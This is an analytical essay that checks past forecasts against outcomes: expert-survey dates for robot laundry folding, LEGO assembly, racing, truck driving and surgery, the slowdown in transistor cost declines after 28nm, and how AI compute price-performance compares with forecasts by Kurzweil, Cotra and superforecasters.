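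## Which physical tasks in surveys of machine learning researchers are still unmet?

Most forecasts for cars and household robots gave a single date rather than a range, so they cannot count as late misses. The 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers is better evidence because half of the answers about each task came with a range. Only three of its 32 tasks need a robot body: folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and running a 5 km race. A robot appears to have met the race milestone in April 2026. Nobody has yet shown a robot that fully meets the laundry or LEGO milestones, and the laundry forecast has reached the end of its range.

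### How the 2016 survey produced its dates

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 21% replied, in May and June 2016. Most worked in universities, and few would have needed to know much about robot hands for their work.

Each respondent got four tasks at random, so only 30 people answered about laundry, 35 about LEGO and 28 about the race. They estimated when each task would be feasible, which the survey defined as when a top lab could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

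AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists median answers separately for two halves of the respondents. One half gave dates (the "fixed-probabilities" framing), and the other gave the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years ("fixed years"). The survey also asked when some occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, would become fully automatable.

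| Task or job | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 50 years | Combined median | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2, 5.5, 10 | 55%, 95%, 99% | 5.6 years | Probably unmet |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 5, 10, 15 | 57.5%, 85%, 99% | 8.4 years | Probably unmet |
| Win a 5 km street race | 5, 10, 20 | 30%, 70%, 95% | 11.8 years | Apparently met in April |
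| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% | 2027 | Unmet |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% | 2053 | Unmet |

Only the fixed-probabilities answers include a stated range. Each task had about 30 respondents, half in each group, so the range for laundry is based on roughly 15 people.

### Why LEGO has two medians

Some articles give the 2016 forecast for LEGO as 10 years and others as 8.4 years, and both are correct. Ten years is the median answer among people who named a year for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues got 8.4 years by combining everybody's answers. They fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve often used for waiting times, to each person's three answers to get that person's probability for every year. Then they averaged the curves and found the point where the average reached 50%.

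One reason for the gap is that the averaged curve includes the other half of the respondents, who gave probabilities for fixed years. Their median answer for LEGO was a 57.5% chance within ten years, so they expected it slightly sooner than the people who named dates. Fixed years usually produced later forecasts, as they did for the race. The forecast for the race was 10 years among people who named dates, while the others gave it only a 30% chance within ten years, and the combined median was 11.8 years.

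Averaging curves can also give a different result from taking the middle answer, even within one group. Suppose one researcher is certain that a task will be feasible within five years, and two others each give it a 30% chance by year eight and 50% by year ten. The middle answer is ten years. But the average probability at year eight is (100% + 30% + 30%) / 3, or 53%, so the averaged curve passes 50% before year eight.

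Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and averaging both require judgement. The 8.4 figure is therefore less precise than its decimal suggests. The fixed-probabilities answers are better for judging a late miss, because the respondents stated the 10% and 90% points themselves.

The labels for "truck driver" and "surgeon" are almost certainly swapped in the 2017 paper's table by region. The table puts truck driver 31 to 46 years away and surgeon 10 to 20, but the paper's abstract gives 2027 for truck driving and 2053 for surgery, in line with the answers that AI Impacts lists.

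### Is laundry a late miss?

The full task is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Summaries often omit part of this. The survey's charts show only "fold laundry", while Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the task as folding as well as the best humans, which is a much higher standard.

The forecast range was mid-2018 to mid-2026, with a 50% chance by late 2021. The task is now about five years overdue by the median date, and the 90% date has just passed.

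Robots now come close on the quality of folding. Sunday's Memo folded 1,860 garments in 121 sessions across 20 test homes, about 15 per session, without a hardware failure or extra training for any home, according to 周. In July Sunday had reported a 99.1% success rate at folding in places new to its model. These are the company's own numbers, but the households used the robot themselves, so frequent bad folding would be hard to hide.

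None of those figures measures speed. A robot could work without help 99.8% of the time and still take five minutes per shirt. Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people at household tasks. If a shop worker needs 20 seconds for a T-shirt (an invented but plausible figure), a robot in that range would need between one minute and just over three. That is much faster than Laundroid, which took five to ten minutes, but still well short of the survey's standard.

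The best-documented commercial work has the same gap. Weave, a San Francisco start-up, uses Physical Intelligence's models to fold customers' clothes in a laundromat, including long sleeves, shorts and trousers in many fabrics. Weave's remote specialists intervene when the robot can't produce a presentable fold. According to Physical Intelligence (2026), adding Weave's own data to the model's early training halved the interventions per load and cut repeated missed grasps by 42%. Both figures compare versions of the robot, which would probably look worse compared with a person, since the median shop worker doesn't regularly need a remote specialist's help.

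The laundromat would not have raised the "validated in lab" grade that Rivière and Denain gave laundry the same month, because the grade covers only unaided robots and the laundromat's remote staff step in.

Towels are easier to fold than clothes because they are all rectangles. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a humanoid with fingers that picks towels from a pile, puts back extras when it grabs two, and traces an edge with its thumb to find the corners. Figure gave no speed or success rate for that demonstration. The published totals from its September 2026 test in rented homes imply that towel folding succeeded about 62% of the time, if Figure ran its three chores equally often. On 3 December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still presented folding a single towel as something robots were only now working out.

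The folding task is probably still unmet, mainly because robots are too slow. The forecast doesn't yet count as a late miss, though, because the definition of "feasible" allows a lab one more year. If someone shows a robot that folds as well and as fast as a shop worker before mid-2027, the task was arguably feasible by mid-2026. Levermore (2023) applied the definition this way when scoring the survey's forecasts for AI Impacts, checking each date a year after it had passed.

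If a lab could have built a fast laundry-folding robot, it probably would have, because several well-funded companies are trying to sell such robots and a fast one would be worth a great deal to them. The lack of one in December 2026 is therefore decent evidence that the task was not feasible in December 2025. That leaves the six months between then and the 90% date. For the forecast to hold, robots would have to become several times faster by next summer without folding worse, which is possible at the current rate of progress but would be surprising.

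A stronger defence of the researchers is that the other half of them, who were asked for a probability, were much less confident. They gave laundry only a 55% chance within ten years and 95% within 20. If their probability rose steadily in between, it would reach 90% around 2035. Averaging the two groups' medians gives roughly a 73% chance by mid-2026, which leaves more than a one-in-four chance that it doesn't happen by then. If the forecast does miss, the miss will come from the 15 or so people who happened to receive the question in the form that produces earlier dates.

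### Is LEGO late?

The LEGO task is to assemble any set, given the pieces and instructions, "using non-specialized robotics hardware". The survey noted that the most advanced robot in 2016 could join single large pieces.

The range for the LEGO task runs from mid-2021 to mid-2031, so the task can be late only against a median. It is late against the combined median of 8.4 years, which fell in late 2024, even with the extra year. The fixed-probabilities median fell in mid-2026, so with the extra year, a robot that appears before mid-2027 could still meet it.

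Robots have improved since 2016. In 2025 the robotics company Generalist showed robot arms with ordinary grippers copying structures of a few bricks. Building a set from a shop is a much longer job. The robot has to find the right piece in a pile, read a diagram, and press the piece on without breaking what it has already built. Many sets also include flexible tubes, stickers and tiny pieces that are awkward even for children's fingers.

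The LEGO task is hard mainly because the robot must be able to build any set. Ordinary sets have hundreds of pieces, and the largest have about 10,000. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins the model, a robot that wants a 90% chance of finishing a 1,000-piece set must average no more than one mistake in about 9,500 placements. Mistakes are easier to fix in LEGO than in cooking, because the robot can pull a wrong piece off and try again. But it first has to notice the mistake, sometimes several pages of instructions later.

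The task is easier than laundry in one way, because it has no speed requirement. A robot could take a week and still qualify, as long as it used general-purpose hands.

The LEGO task is less clearly unmet than the laundry task. Few companies would make money from a robot that assembles toys, so the best labs may not have tried seriously. A lab with Physical Intelligence's or Figure's resources might manage simple sets within a year if it tried. Managing any set, including the huge ones, seems less likely, given how robots perform on long household chores. The task is probably unmet, which would make it late against the combined median forecast but still within that forecast's range.

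### Truck drivers, surgeons and electricians

Grace and colleagues summarised one survey forecast as AI outperforming people at "driving a truck (by 2027)". The survey question covered the whole occupation, so machines would have to do everything a truck driver does, better and more cheaply.

AI Impacts warns that people give later dates for an occupation than for a task that sounds nearly the same. A question about driving a lorry down a motorway would probably have had an earlier median, and robots would be closer to doing that task.

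Driverless trucks started on motorways. The American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody driving, then put an observer back in the driver's seat within weeks at the truck maker's request. Fixed routes between depots are an easier place to start, as the Phoenix suburbs were for Waymo. A truck driver also has to handle city streets, unfamiliar loading docks and snow, secure the load and deal with a burst tyre. No company has a machine that does all of that, let alone more cheaply than a person.

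The forecast range for truck driving runs from mid-2021 to mid-2036. Truck driving is slightly late by the fixed-probabilities median, which passed in mid-2026, but not yet due by the combined median of 2027. The forecast looks much better than what car companies were promising in the year of the survey.

Surgery is not late. The respondents gave it a 10% chance by mid-2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2046 (2053 in the combined figures), so not reaching it by mid-2026 would be the expected outcome. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon controlling it, but the organs were outside the body and this is one stage of one operation.

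*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey that added seven new tasks, one of which was physical. The task was to install the wiring in a new home, with the same information a human electrician would get and no further help. The combined median forecast was 17 years, or 2040, the longest for any of the robot tasks. A long forecast is sensible because the job involves ladders, drilling, and pulling cable through spaces where the robot can't see its own hands.

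The respondents gave an even longer median forecast, 27 years, for another of the new tasks, which was solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a solution to one such problem less than three years later, while most of the 17 years forecast for house wiring remain. The 2016 respondents had made the same mistake with a larger gap, putting laundry 5.6 years away and publishable mathematical research 43.4. They misjudged which tasks would be hard, so some of their forecasts were too early and others too late.

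### The race that a robot won

The race milestone is to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km through city streets, "using a bipedal robot body". In April 2026 a two-legged robot ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than six minutes faster than any person had run the distance. It averaged about 11:57 per 5 km.

At the start of 2026, the human records for 5 km were 12:49 on the road and 12:35 on the track. At its average pace over 21 km, the robot would finish 52 seconds, or more than 300 metres, ahead of a runner on road-record pace. Overheating and battery drain become bigger problems with distance, so the robot could presumably hold that pace for 5 km.

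Whether this meets the milestone depends on the robot's autonomy and the race conditions. The first robots to finish a race like this could be fast remote-controlled machines, which presumably would not count in a survey about AI. The winner, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, steered itself. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished sooner, but the rules favoured robots that ran without an operator. The course was on real city roads, but barriers separated the robots from the human runners, so the winner did not have to overtake people who might swerve. Requiring a 5 km race in a shared lane seems too strict, since the question was about speed and the margin is enormous.

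On that reading, the race happened about two years before its combined median of spring 2028, but within the stated range of mid-2021 to mid-2036, so it was not an early miss. Among people who named dates, the median was ten years, and the robot ran nine years and ten or eleven months after they answered. That is very close, although with about 14 people in the group, some of the accuracy was luck.

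Under the definition of "feasible", if a lab could do the task in April 2026, it was arguably feasible up to a year earlier. But the winner of the same event in April 2025 took two hours and 40 minutes, with people changing its batteries during the race. That result gave spectators little reason to expect that robots would soon outrun every human. Feasibility is hard to forecast, for laundry as well as running, because the evidence can look poor even a year before a robot succeeds.

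Survey respondents expected robots to fold laundry in 5.6 years and win a running race in 11.8, but the race came first. Robots can outrun the best athletes but can't yet fold clothes as fast as a shop assistant. The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) makes this contrast in its headline, which calls laundry the real test. Running repeats one motion on a surface that hardly changes. Engineers can practise it in simulation millions of times, and stronger motors and better cooling directly increase speed. Cloth takes a new shape every time the robot touches it, and better motors don't help a gripper find the sleeve.

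### Why the later surveys gave later dates

AI Impacts repeated the survey in summer 2022, with 738 respondents, and in October 2023, with 2,778. The task questions and the method of combining answers stayed essentially the same. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two and offered $50 for taking part, and each task received about 250 estimates, up from about 30 in 2016. The wider pool made almost no difference to the forecasts for physical tasks, as those from the new and old venues differed by less than three months on laundry, LEGO and the race.

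In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the later surveys with the first. Of 18 tasks, 15 had later forecast dates than in 2016 and three had earlier ones. The dates for truck driver and surgeon also moved later. The chart of 2023 medians shows truck driver beside tasks expected in about 12 years, or around 2035, eight years after the original forecast date.

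Twelve of the 15 tasks whose forecasts moved later need no robot, which weakens the case for reading the change as an admission that the field had been too optimistic. The 18 tasks appear to be those in the 2016 paper's main chart, which includes laundry, LEGO and the race. On the medians that Alexander lists, the three that moved earlier were proving publishable theorems, winning the Putnam mathematics competition and writing a bestselling novel. The other 15 moved later, including winning at poker, which AI had already done in 2019.

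Some of the movement would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind. A forecast made in 2016 includes the possibility that the task would be feasible by 2022. Once 2022 arrives without it, the forecaster has to drop that possibility, and the median of what is left is later. If $F(t)$ is the original probability that the task is feasible within $t$ years, and six years have passed without it, the new median $m$ is the point where

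$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(6)}{2}$$

For laundry, drawing straight lines between the three stated points gives $F(6)$ of about 0.54, so the new median is where the original curve reaches 0.77. That is 8.6 years after the survey, or early 2025. The same calculation for the other two tasks gives this comparison, using Alexander's medians for 2016 and 2022:

| Task | 2016 median | The 2016 forecast updated only for time passing | 2022 median |
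|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | Late 2021 | 2025 | 2027 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |
| Win a 5 km street race | 2026 | 2028 | 2032 |

The passage of time accounts for the whole change in the LEGO forecast and about three of the five and a half years of change in the laundry forecast. Only the race forecast changed mostly for another reason.

Alexander suggests that people asked when a hard but not impossible task will be achieved give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever year they are asked. The race fits this pattern exactly, since it was forecast to be ten years away in both 2016 and 2022. The forecast for laundry barely changed, from five and a half years to five. LEGO doesn't fit, since its forecast fell from ten years to five. Across all 32 tasks, the median date moved three years later between the two surveys, half the six years it would have moved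 if the tasks had stayed equally far away.

Only about 6% of those who answered in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the surveys mostly do not record people revising their forecasts. The forecast dates also did not move steadily later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate 2019 survey in which researchers were more optimistic about LEGO than the 2016 group had been.

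A later date in a later survey is weak evidence that a task is behind schedule, because the new respondents could be further from the truth than the old ones. The 2016 respondents who named dates predicted mid-2026 for the race and were right to within a few months. The median answer in 2022 was 2032, even though respondents had six more years of progress to look at.

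## Has the cost of a transistor stopped falling?

The forecasts for cars, robots and survey tasks gave dates for events, but the cost of a transistor is a trend, so it counts as late if it falls more slowly than the low end of its stated range. Transistors are the switches that make up a chip, and for about half a century engineers made them cheaper almost every year. Since about 2012 the cost has fallen much more slowly, and by some measures it has not fallen at all.

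### Moore's law as a claim about cost

Moore's law, best known as a prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double every year or two, began as an argument about cost. Gordon Moore explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) that a piece of silicon in its package costs about the same however many components it holds, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But a circuit with more components is more likely to have a defect, and past a certain number of components, the discarded circuits cost more than the extra components save.

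In 1965, each component cost least when a circuit had about 50 of them. Moore expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975. He expected each component to cost a tenth as much by 1970, which is a fall of 37% a year.

The same reasoning gives the cost of a transistor today:

$$\text{cost per transistor} = \frac{\text{wafer cost}}{\text{transistors per area} \times \text{usable area} \times \text{yield}}$$

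A new process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, fits more transistors into each square millimetre but also raises the cost of a wafer, the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. If the share of those chips that work (the yield) stays the same, transistors get cheaper only when density rises faster than wafer cost.

McLellan (2013) writes in *Want 10nm Wafers?* that each node traditionally halved the area of a transistor and raised the cost of a wafer by about 15%. On those figures, a transistor became about 42% cheaper at each node (1.15 / 2 = 0.575), although McLellan puts the saving at 35%.

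Over longer periods the cost of processing a given area of silicon hardly rose, because factories periodically moved to larger wafers. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2017) shows that if this cost stays constant and a transistor's area halves every three years, the transistor's cost falls by 21% a year. From the mid-1990s the industry introduced a node every two years, which raises the rate of decline to 29%. Flamm therefore puts the historic decline at 20% to 30% a year.

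### What the roadmaps expected

Chip makers and their suppliers coordinated research through a shared plan, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). The 2009 edition reports that the cost per function, meaning per transistor or bit of memory, had historically fallen by roughly 25% to 29% a year. The 2011 edition repeats that range and keeps 29% a year as its target.

The 2011 edition already contained reasons to doubt the target. It forecast that the number of transistors on a processor would double only every three years after 2013. At a constant cost per chip, the cost per transistor would then fall 21% a year, not 29%. It also forecast that factories would start volume production in 2015 or 2016 on 450 mm wafers, which have more than twice the area of the 300 mm wafers in use since about 2002. The larger wafers had not arrived by 2017, when Flamm considered it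 highly uncertain that they ever would.

The roadmap's 2009 edition describes it as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus, and the 2011 edition calls its own cost model "idealized and simplistic". But the 2009 edition also says people could reasonably base forecasts on targets that manufacturers knew how to meet. So 25% to 29% a year is the closest thing to a stated range for the 2010s, though nobody attached probabilities to either end.

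### The claim that costs stopped falling at 28nm

In March 2014 Zvi Or-Bach argued that 28nm, then the newest node in wide use, was the last to follow Moore's law. In his summary in Design & Reuse's *28 nm* (2014), he wrote that engineers could still make transistors smaller but not cheaper. Or-Bach (2014) blamed the rising cost of printing patterns on silicon, along with on-chip memory and input-output circuits. He runs MonolithIC 3D, which develops ways to stack layers of transistors, so he would benefit if chip makers stopped shrinking them.

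Others had reached similar conclusions. Handel Jones (2015), in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, recalls that his consultancy, IBS, projected in March 2012 that a logic gate (a small group of transistors) would cost more at 20nm and 16/14nm than before. Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom pay other companies to manufacture their chips, and Flamm cites their complaints that costs were falling more slowly or had stopped falling. Customers always have a reason to complain about prices, but Nvidia and AMD also skipped 20nm for their graphics chips and stayed on 28nm for five years. In 2015 a Samsung marketing director admitted that the company's transistors had become more expensive at 14nm.

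Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, revived the argument in December 2023, when he showed a chart of the cost of 100 million gates at an engineering conference. Or-Bach quotes its conclusion that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Previously, each generation had cut the cost by about 30%. TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* describes the chart as showing a flat cost, while Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* describes it as showing a rise since 2012.

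### Why each new node saved less

A factory prints a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto the wafer. Below 28nm, the lines were too close together for existing machines to print in one exposure, so engineers split the most detailed layers between two or more masks and printed them in turn, a technique called multiple patterning. This kept density rising, but every extra exposure added steps and therefore cost. *Paradigm Shift in Semiconductor Industry* (Or-Bach, 2014) shows the effect with a chart from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

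Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a much shorter wavelength, so one exposure can replace several. In *Economics in the 3D Era*, Scotten Jones (2020) expected EUV to reduce the number of masks. But each machine costs well over $100 million, so EUV replaced some of the cost of extra steps with equipment costs.

Chip factories have become more expensive. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a plant able to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at 2nm. Manufacturers once reused 60% to 70% of their equipment when they changed nodes, but they can now reuse much less because the newest transistors have a different structure.

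The other problem is that some parts of a chip have almost stopped shrinking. Scotten Jones's 2024 analysis for SemiWiki used measurements of ten advanced chips, in which logic took up slightly less than half of the area, memory cells slightly less than a third, and input-output and analog circuits most of the rest. The memory cells had barely shrunk at the latest nodes, and the input-output and analog circuits were shrinking more slowly than logic.

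Suppose a new node halves the area of the logic, which fills 48% of a chip, and leaves everything else the same size. The chip shrinks by only 24%, so it becomes cheaper only if the price of a wafer rises by less than about 32%. If the whole chip had halved in area, the wafer price could have almost doubled.

Designers can avoid some of this expense by splitting a chip into smaller pieces, called chiplets, and making the memory and input-output circuits on older nodes. Jones and colleagues estimated in 2021 that this could halve the cost of a large chip. But this one-time saving does not restore the old annual decline.

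### Why some analysts found that costs were still falling

Intel disputed the 28nm claim. William Holt, then the head of Intel's manufacturing, accepted in *Moore's Law* (2016) that the cost per square millimetre was rising faster than before. He argued that density had also risen faster, which kept the cost per transistor on its historic trend. Vivek Singh, another Intel engineer, had shown a similar chart the previous year. In *Intel* (2015), Or-Bach asked whom to believe when estimates differed so widely.

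Intel's cost per transistor fell by 89% between 2002 and 2014, according to figures that Flamm extracted from a chart Intel showed investors. That is about 17% a year, which is slower than the roadmap's range. The fastest decline, from 2012 to 2014, was 22% a year. Flamm noticed that the area per transistor shrank by exactly the same percentage at five nodes in a row, which suggests that Intel had used a long-run trend instead of actual measurements. Intel's next node was then at least four years away instead of two, which would have slowed the annual decline further.

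Scotten Jones, whose company sold cost models to the industry, was also more optimistic at first. In a 2017 talk that he summarised for SemiWiki, he found that cost reductions had paused between 20nm and 16nm because manufacturers introduced a new three-dimensional transistor without making it smaller. He expected the reductions to resume at the historical rate, but by 2024 he expected only modest ones.

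| Source | What it covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, as reported by Flamm | Intel's own manufacturing cost | Down 14–18% a year from 2002 to 2012, then 22% a year to 2014 |
| Scotten Jones, 2017 | Modelled manufacturing cost of logic | A pause from 20nm to 16nm, then a return to the historical rate |
| Shah, 2023 | 100 million gates | Flat since 28nm |
| Scotten Jones, 2024 | Modelled cost of logic and memory separately | Logic rises at 2nm; memory trends upward |
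| Bajarin, 2026 | Modelled cost of a large AI chip, including yield | Almost flat up to 3nm, then rising |

Much of the disagreement comes from which costs each analyst includes. Jones's 2020 model leaves out yield, masks and design. A set of masks cost $1.2 million at 28nm and $10.5 million at 7nm. The mask cost hardly matters to a company that processes 100,000 wafers with one set. For a company that processes only 100, Jones calculated that masks make each wafer 18 times as expensive at 7nm and five times as expensive at 28nm.

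Design costs have a similar effect. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost $170 million at 28nm and $270 million at 16/14nm. For a phone maker that sells 100 million chips, the design cost per chip would rise from $1.70 to $2.70. For a company that sells a million, it would rise from $170 to $270, which could easily cancel any saving on the transistors. This is how Flamm reconciles GlobalFoundries' chart of its own processing costs with a chart by Handel Jones in which gates became more expensive after 28nm.

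The price a customer pays also includes the manufacturer's profit. Flamm found that the export price of South Korean DRAM, the main memory in computers, fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2011 and then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. That is consistent with costs falling more slowly, but only three companies made nearly all the world's DRAM by then, so weaker competition may explain part of the change.

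### Is a 2nm transistor more expensive than a 3nm one?

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, began mass production at 2nm around the end of 2025. In late 2024 TechSpot reported that 2nm would fit about 15% more transistors into the same area than 3nm, and cited an IBS estimate that each wafer would cost 50% more. At those figures, each transistor would cost about 30% more.

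TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) gives a much smaller price increase from 3nm to 2nm. Both accounts put a 2nm wafer at about $30,000, so the difference comes from the price they use for a 3nm wafer.

| | 3nm wafer | 2nm wafer | Change per wafer | Change per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumoured prices | $20,000 | $30,000 | +50% | +30% |
| TrendForce, top of its 3nm price range | $27,000 | $30,000 | +11% | −3% |
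| TrendForce, bottom of its 3nm price range | $25,000 | $30,000 | +20% | +4% |

The latest reports support the smaller increase. *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (董, August 2026) gives the starting price of a 2nm wafer as $30,000, still 10% to 20% above 3nm. If yields are equal, a transistor therefore costs roughly the same at both nodes. But yields may be lower at 2nm, because a new process usually has more defects. For example, with invented figures, if 80% of a customer's chips worked at 3nm but only 70% at 2nm, the lower yield would add 14% to the cost of each working 2nm transistor.

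Older nodes are also becoming more expensive, which can make a new one seem cheaper. TSMC raised the price of some 3nm processes by up to 15% in the second half of 2026, according to 董. For a customer paying the full increase, 2nm transistors are 9% to 16% cheaper than 3nm ones, but only because 3nm prices rose.

*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to raise prices on advanced nodes by a further 5% to 10% in 2027, with an additional premium of 10% to 15% for customers who need extra capacity for high-performance chips. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that some chip designers have already received notices. Without the premium, a 2nm wafer would cost between $31,500 and $33,000, and its transistors would cost 1% to 15% more than 3nm transistors did in 2025.

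Much of the recent increase is probably profit. TSMC has made 3nm chips for several years, and processes normally become cheaper to run as yields improve. TSMC can charge more because its advanced factories are full and AI companies want more chips. According to 董, TSMC is even raising prices at 28nm, by up to 10%, and banks expect the company's earnings to grow. Higher costs explain some of the increase, since TSMC is also building factories abroad. TrendForce cites AMD as saying that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5% to 20% more than equivalent chips from Taiwan.

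TSMC does not publish profit margins for each node, but its gross margin across all products was about 60% in 2025. At that margin, a $30,000 wafer would cost about $12,000 to make, though new nodes usually have below-average margins at first.

Manufacturing cost could have risen faster than price at 2nm. TechSpot describes the IBS estimate of 50% as an increase in cost. If TSMC's costs rose that much while its price rose by 10% to 20%, the manufacturing cost per transistor rose by 30%, customers paid about the same per transistor as before, and TSMC earned a lower margin.

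Bajarin finds a steeper rise for large AI chips, because more of them are lost to defects. In his model, a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at 5nm and will cost roughly $11 at A16, the node that follows 2nm. He is more confident that the cost is rising than about the exact figures. The model also relies on estimates of wafer prices, which include TSMC's profit, so part of the rise may come from that profit.

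### Is this a late miss?

A 28nm wafer cost roughly $3,000 in 2014, according to TechSpot, so a 2nm wafer costs about ten times as much. Logic density has risen more. Scotten Jones puts it at 36 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 16nm process in 2015 and just under 300 million for the densest process in 2024. If density also doubled between 28nm and 16nm, and rose by 15% at 2nm, the total increase is about 19-fold.

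On that estimate, the price of a logic transistor fell by almost half in 11 years, or about 6% a year. The price per transistor fell less on real chips, because they cannot reach the maximum density everywhere and their memory cells shrank less than their logic. This is one reason Shah's chart could show no fall. Or-Bach was right that the old rate of decline had ended, but he was probably wrong that logic transistors stopped getting cheaper after 28nm.

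If costs had fallen by 25% to 29% a year, as the roadmap projected, transistors that cost $100 in 2014 would have cost between $2 and $4 in 2025. They cost about $53 on the estimate for logic, or about $100 if the price stayed flat. A rise in TSMC's profit margin cannot explain a gap that large. Even if TSMC had sold 28nm wafers at cost and now kept 60% of the price of a 2nm wafer as profit, its manufacturing cost per logic transistor would have fallen by only about 13% a year, roughly half the low end of the roadmap's range.

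Some forecasters expected the slowdown. IBS's projection for 20nm was broadly right, as Nvidia and AMD showed by skipping that node. Merritt (2017), in *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, reports that the ITRS's successor forecast in a white paper that chip costs would keep falling until 2024. That date agrees well with Bajarin's finding that costs improved slightly up to 3nm and then began to rise, but not with Shah's flat line.

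Transistor costs fell clearly more slowly than 25% to 29% a year, which is a miss if that range counts as a forecast. The ITRS is harder to fault, because it published a historical range and a target and warned readers not to treat every number as a prediction. But anyone who used the range to forecast computing costs predicted a much faster decline than occurred.

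## Did slower transistor savings hold back the computing that AI uses?

The price of a logic transistor fell by only about 6% a year between 2014 and 2025, but AI companies care about the price of computing. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing each year. That growth is much slower than Ray Kurzweil's well-known forecasts required, but faster than most later forecasters assumed.

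### What forecasters assumed about hardware

In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil equated the human brain with 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. Between those dates, price-performance (the operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys) would have to double every ten months. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his argument for runaway technological change in 2045 uses a more cautious figure of 10¹⁷ computations a second per $1,000 in the early 2030s. He gave no range for any of these figures.

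Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI, and when someone could afford it. The date depended on the price of computing, how much companies would be willing to spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computing needed.

For hardware, Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 0.4 quintillion FLOP (arithmetic operations) in 2025, and that the price would then halve every 2.5 years until a dollar bought a million quintillion, around 2078. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, derives the same ceiling on FLOP per dollar from physical limits on energy use and an electricity price of about one cent per kilowatt-hour. Nobody can test the ceiling for decades, but the starting level and the halving time are already testable.

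Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between two trends. Price-performance had doubled every three to four years from about 2008 to 2018, but every one to two years for much longer before that. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) had found the same slowdown, from a tenfold gain every four years to one every 10 to 16. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gave an 80% chance that the report's hardware milestones were too optimistic. It also objected that entering single numbers without ranges had made Cotra's final spread of dates too narrow.

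The superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did give ranges. Hadshar converted their answers into Cotra's units in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Their median halving time was 4.1 years, with a 90% range of 2.6 to 7.5 years.

### What a dollar of computing bought

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. This ratio doubled every 1.7 years from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

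| Forecast | Value and range | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: calculations a second for $1,000 around 2023 | 10,000 trillion; no range | 130 trillion in 2023 | Far too optimistic |
| Cotra, 2020: FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 0.4 quintillion; no range | 4.2 quintillion by 2023 | Far too pessimistic |
| Cotra, 2020: price-halving time | 2.5 years; no range | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | Slightly too pessimistic so far |
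| Superforecasters, 2022: FLOP per dollar in 2024 | 0.7 quintillion (0.36–1.5) | 4.2 quintillion by 2023 | Faster than the range |
| Superforecasters, 2022: price-halving time, 2024–2050 | 4.1 years (2.6–7.5) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | Too pessimistic so far |

The figure of 130 trillion comes from Kurzweil's chart, which he discussed in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. His forecast was 77 times higher. Epoch AI's average for the end of 2025 works out to about 175 trillion operations a second per $1,000, if each operation uses 8-bit numbers. If that figure doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy the computing power Kurzweil equates with a human brain around the end of 2035, about 12 years later than he forecast.

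One defence of Kurzweil is that a few years of data cover only one kind of hardware. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits a curve to a much longer history and gets a current doubling time of about 0.93 years, on the theory that each kind of hardware slows down before a faster-improving one replaces it. Such a replacement could still happen, but it would come too late to make his 2023 date correct.

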